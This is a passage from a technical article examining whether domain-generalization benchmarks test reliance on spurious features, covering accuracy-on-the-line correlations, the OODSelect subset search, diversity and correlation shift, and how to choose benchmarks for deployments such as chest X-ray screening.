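On Camelyon17, the result also depends on which models one trains. Miller and colleagues saw no precise trend among networks trained from scratch, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues included pretrained networks and measured Pearson correlations of 0.80 or 0.99, depending on the hospital. The models' rankings in and out of distribution agree less well than the Pearson correlations suggest. On Terra Incognita, VLCS and hospital 5, much of the correlation probably comes from the wide gap between poor and good models. Comparing CORAL with ERM on the same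 ResNet-50 involves a much narrower range of accuracies, where in-distribution accuracy is a weaker guide to out-of-distribution accuracy.

### What a positive line leaves open

The argument that rules out a well-specified split assumes that every possible model lies on the line. But a measured line covers only the models that somebody trained, and models trained in the same way may all rely on the spurious feature to the same degree.

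In the coyote example, suppose the background has no signal at the test camera ($m=0$), so the split is well-specified. Among models that balance shape and background differently, those that rely more on the background do better at the training cameras and worse at the test camera. A classifier that uses shape alone has 81.6% accuracy both in and out of distribution, while the best training classifier has 93.3% in distribution and 70.5% out of distribution.

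Suppose that all the models balance shape and background as the best training classifier does, and differ only in how much weight they put on irrelevant noise. If $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as a model puts more weight on noise, the model's probit accuracy is $1.5s$ in distribution and $0.54s$ at the test camera. The points lie on a perfect line with a slope of 0.36, even though the split is well-specified. A model on this line with 81.6% in-distribution accuracy scores 62.7% at the test camera. The shape classifier scores 81.6% in both settings, which puts it 19 points above the line.

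A strong positive line among ERM models can therefore appear even when the split is a useful test. It becomes good evidence against the split if the models also differ in how much they rely on the suspected feature, for example because some trained on cropped or greyscale images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that trained a more diverse set of models and found weak or inverse relations on some real datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes earlier evidence that the positive line holds for most but not all datasets and configurations.

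Whether the scores fall on a line also depends on the measure used. On CivilComments, the correlation is 0.98 for average accuracy. But in the WILDS experiments, which measured accuracy on the worst demographic group, Group DRO clearly beat ERM on a different split of the same dataset. Average accuracy gives little weight to a small group on which a spurious feature misleads the model.

Even a truly misspecified split can be the right one for someone deploying a model. If the background keeps half its signal at new cameras, a classifier that uses it is right 84.6% of the time, and one that ignores it is right only 81.6% of the time. A biologist who expects cameras like these should use the background, and a benchmark that rewards doing so is a sound guide for choosing a model. Stanford HAI overstates the problem when it says that such benchmarks contain no spurious correlations that models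 should ignore. They may contain features that remain useful in the chosen test domain but would mislead a model elsewhere, as a chest tube would.

A weak or negative correlation can also have more than one cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can make the correlation negative. To fit a wrongly labelled image, a model has to use whatever distinguishes that image from others of its kind. This may reduce accuracy only slightly in-distribution but much more in a domain where the nuisance features vary more. A benchmark can therefore pass the correlation check because of poor labelling, even if it has no spurious feature for a method to discard.

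### Subsets on which the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious features do harm models on the standard benchmarks, but that averaging over the whole test domain conceals it. Their method, OODSelect, searches the test domain for images on which better models do worse. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies test image $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the search selects image $j$. The accuracy of model $i$ on a subset of $S$ images is

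$$a_i(s)=\frac1S\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j.$$

OODSelect looks for the subset with the lowest correlation between this accuracy and in-distribution accuracy:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(a^{\mathrm{in}}),\,\Phi^{-1}\big(a(s)\big)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j s_j=S.$$

There are too many subsets to try all of them, so the search lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for missing the target size, and uses gradient descent. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak and recommend the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

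| Test domain | Images or comments | Size of that subset | Share | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
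| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The subset covers more than half of the test set only for the chest X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues state that using Spearman correlations does not change their conclusions, but the Spearman correlation is positive on hospital 5 and PACS. Better models usually rank higher on those two subsets, so a minority of extreme models probably produces the negative Pearson correlations.

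The search itself could create the effect, because among thousands of images there will always be some that weak models get right by luck and strong models get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20%, and calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%, so that luck in the first group would not carry over to the last. They also separated whole families of networks, for instance by searching with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. On the chest X-rays, this weakened the correlation but did not change its direction. Random subsets of any substantial size kept a strong positive correlation.

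These checks show that the reversal is a stable property of the images, but they do not identify its cause, which could also be wrong labels in the test set. In a two-class task, a model that recognises the true class with accuracy $p$ is marked correct on $1-p$ of the wrongly labelled images, so better models score lower on those images even if no spurious feature is involved.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that their subsets differ from the images that models most often misclassify, on which the correlation is usually near zero. This comparison is uninformative for small subsets, because almost every model misclassifies all the hardest images, leaving hardly any variation to correlate. It is more useful for larger subsets. The correlation was −0.40 on the 5,000 hardest X-rays, compared with −0.98 on the 5,000 selected by OODSelect. Difficult or mislabelled images may explain part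 of the reversal there, but probably not most of it.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on the datasets. The models that did better on the in-distribution images also did better on the selected subsets, and the weakest correlation on each dataset ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the subsets consisted mainly of wrong labels, the better models should have done worse on them. The reversal therefore seems to come from something models learn from the training domains.

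It is harder to say what distinguishes the selected images. At the Terra Incognita camera, the images that the search left out tended to resemble the training images, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, while selected ones showed partly hidden animals or came from an infrared camera. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for miscellaneous pleural conditions, compared with 61% in the full set, a modest difference. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also had AI models describe what set the subsets apart, but they acknowledge that this approach was unreliable. For the PACS sketches, the descriptions included "extreme weather conditions", which is not a plausible explanation.

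The subsets are useful for stress-testing new methods, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released them, so others can use them without training thousands of models. But accuracy on them does not estimate accuracy in deployment, because the search selected images on which strong models do relatively badly. If a method improves accuracy on a subset, researchers should also test it on the full domain, where ignoring the same features may reduce accuracy.

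### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A more direct way to check a split is to measure how its test domain differs from its training data. *OoD-Bench* (2021) divides this difference into two parts. Diversity shift occurs when the test domain has features that do not appear in training, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both but goes with different labels in each. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of interpretable models, still uses this division.

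Let $z$ stand for the features that do not determine the label, such as colour or style, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. If $z$ has a limited number of possible values, the two shifts are

$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\sum_{z\in\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\sum_{z\in\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|.$$

$\mathcal S$ contains the values that occur in only one of the distributions, and $\mathcal T$ those that occur in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

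If $z$ is the style of a picture in PACS and sketches are the test domain, no style occurs in both training and testing, so diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. In the 10% split of Colored MNIST, where $z$ is colour, half the digits are red in both training and testing, so diversity shift is 0. A red digit has the label 1 with probability 0.85 in training and 0.10 in testing, and a green digit has it with probability 0.15 in training and 0.90 in testing, so correlation shift is 0.75.

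Correlation shift can be high even if some other feature predicts the label equally well in every domain, which is when an invariant predictor helps. This is because, unlike the concept shift that Zhang and colleagues estimated for NICO++, it does not compare the correct labels for whole images. Nobody has a list of the features in $z$, so *OoD-Bench* estimates diversity shift and correlation shift from a network's features, and the estimates depend on what that network has learned.

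*OoD-Bench* found that most of the datasets it measured were dominated by one of two kinds of shift, and that most algorithms did not do equally well on both groups of datasets. The conference version (2022) uses Colored MNIST as its example of correlation shift. An average over both groups mixes how well a method handles unfamiliar images with how well it ignores a misleading feature.

A split can have high correlation shift without being well-specified, because it can penalise reliance on a spurious feature only if that feature predicts the label well enough in training for a model to learn to use it. When the 90% domain of Colored MNIST is the test domain, colour agrees with the label 45% of the time in the pooled training data and 90% of the time in the test data, which gives a correlation shift of 0.45. But colour is nearly useless for predicting the label in training, so ERM learns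 the shape rule.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that methods may struggle even where spurious features do change. It suggests that simple, strongly shifting signals such as colour suit methods that use domain or group labels, while the subtler shifts in DomainBed's photographs can violate the conditions for learning to remove them. How much a better method could gain also depends on the amount of training data. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0% out-of-distribution and a reference model that saw only greyscale images scored 82.0%. With the same spurious feature but 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%.

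### Locating the failure inside a model

A low score on the test domain does not reveal whether a model used a misleading feature or never learned a useful one. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* separates such causes by dividing the network into a representation and a classifier, its last layer, and using labelled test images for diagnosis. There are four ways to fail:

- **Underfitting.** The model makes many mistakes even on the training domains.
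- **Inseparable classes.** A new last layer trained on labelled test images still cannot tell the classes apart, so the representation lacks the necessary information.
- **Misalignment.** One last layer works for the training domains and another for the test domain, but no single layer works for both.
- **A poor classifier.** A last layer that works for all the domains exists, but training found a different one.

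Misalignment is the typical sign of a spurious feature that reverses. Suppose a network's representation of Colored MNIST contains only colour. A last layer that follows colour is right 85% of the time in training, and one that goes against colour is right 90% of the time on the 10% domain. No single last layer can do well on both. If the representation also contained shape, the failure would lie in the classifier, and retraining the last layer on better-balanced data might fix it.

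On Colored MNIST, most algorithms failed because they made representations similar only across the training domains. On Camelyon17, making representations invariant reduced their quality at the unseen hospital, and a stronger invariance penalty would make this worse. These are two different problems, but both appear as lost accuracy in a results table. The main cause varied with the method and the length of training, so one diagnosis does not apply to every model tested on a dataset. The analysis needs labelled test images, so researchers should use it to understand a benchmark, not to choose the model they report.

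### Choosing a benchmark for a deployment

Benchmarks built specifically around spurious correlations often disagree about which methods are best. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one such benchmark could perform poorly on another. They propose three requirements: ordinary training should fail on the benchmark because of the spurious feature, the benchmark should separate good methods from bad ones, and its results should agree with those of similar benchmarks. Some popular benchmarks did not meet these requirements. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which is better than choosing the method with the highest average across dissimilar tasks.

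Similarity should refer to the expected change in the data as well as the subject matter. Camera-trap photos and chest X-rays look very different, but with both, a model may have to handle new equipment or a cue that no longer predicts the label. The table lists common concerns and a suitable kind of split for each.

| Concern in deployment | Suitable split | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Images will look different, but the same cues should work | New cameras, hospitals or styles, as in WILDS or PACS | That ERM does worse on the test domain than a model trained there |
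| A known cue will weaken or reverse | A split in which that cue loses most of its signal or reverses | That a model unable to use the cue beats ERM on the test domain |
| Small groups may be misclassified | Test data with group labels, scored on the worst group | That each group has enough examples for a reliable score |
| Nobody knows which cues will fail | Several splits with different kinds of shift, reported separately | That models with equal in-distribution accuracy differ on the test domain |

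For the first concern, accuracy on the line suggests that improving in-distribution accuracy, perhaps with a better backbone, is a sensible way to prepare for the new domain, so it is no reason to reject a benchmark. Miller and colleagues leave open whether this approach is the only or best one.

The second concern needs the strictest check, which is usually possible to run. A hospital worried about chest tubes could collect X-rays taken before treatment, ask radiologists to label them, and use them to compare a normally trained network with one trained on images with the tubes masked. If the network trained on masked images does better on the untreated patients, the split penalises reliance on tubes, and the hospital can use the split to compare methods. If the normal network does better, either the tubes matter less than the hospital feared or masking removed useful parts of the lung. Examining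 individual errors would help distinguish the two.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks without accuracy on the line, according to Stanford HAI, and warn against averaging results across datasets. They also recommend selecting models by criteria that reflect the intended use. In the hospital example, this means using some of the untreated patients' X-rays to choose a model and keeping others for the final test. Validation on treated patients would favour the network that relies on tubes, however well the test set was designed.
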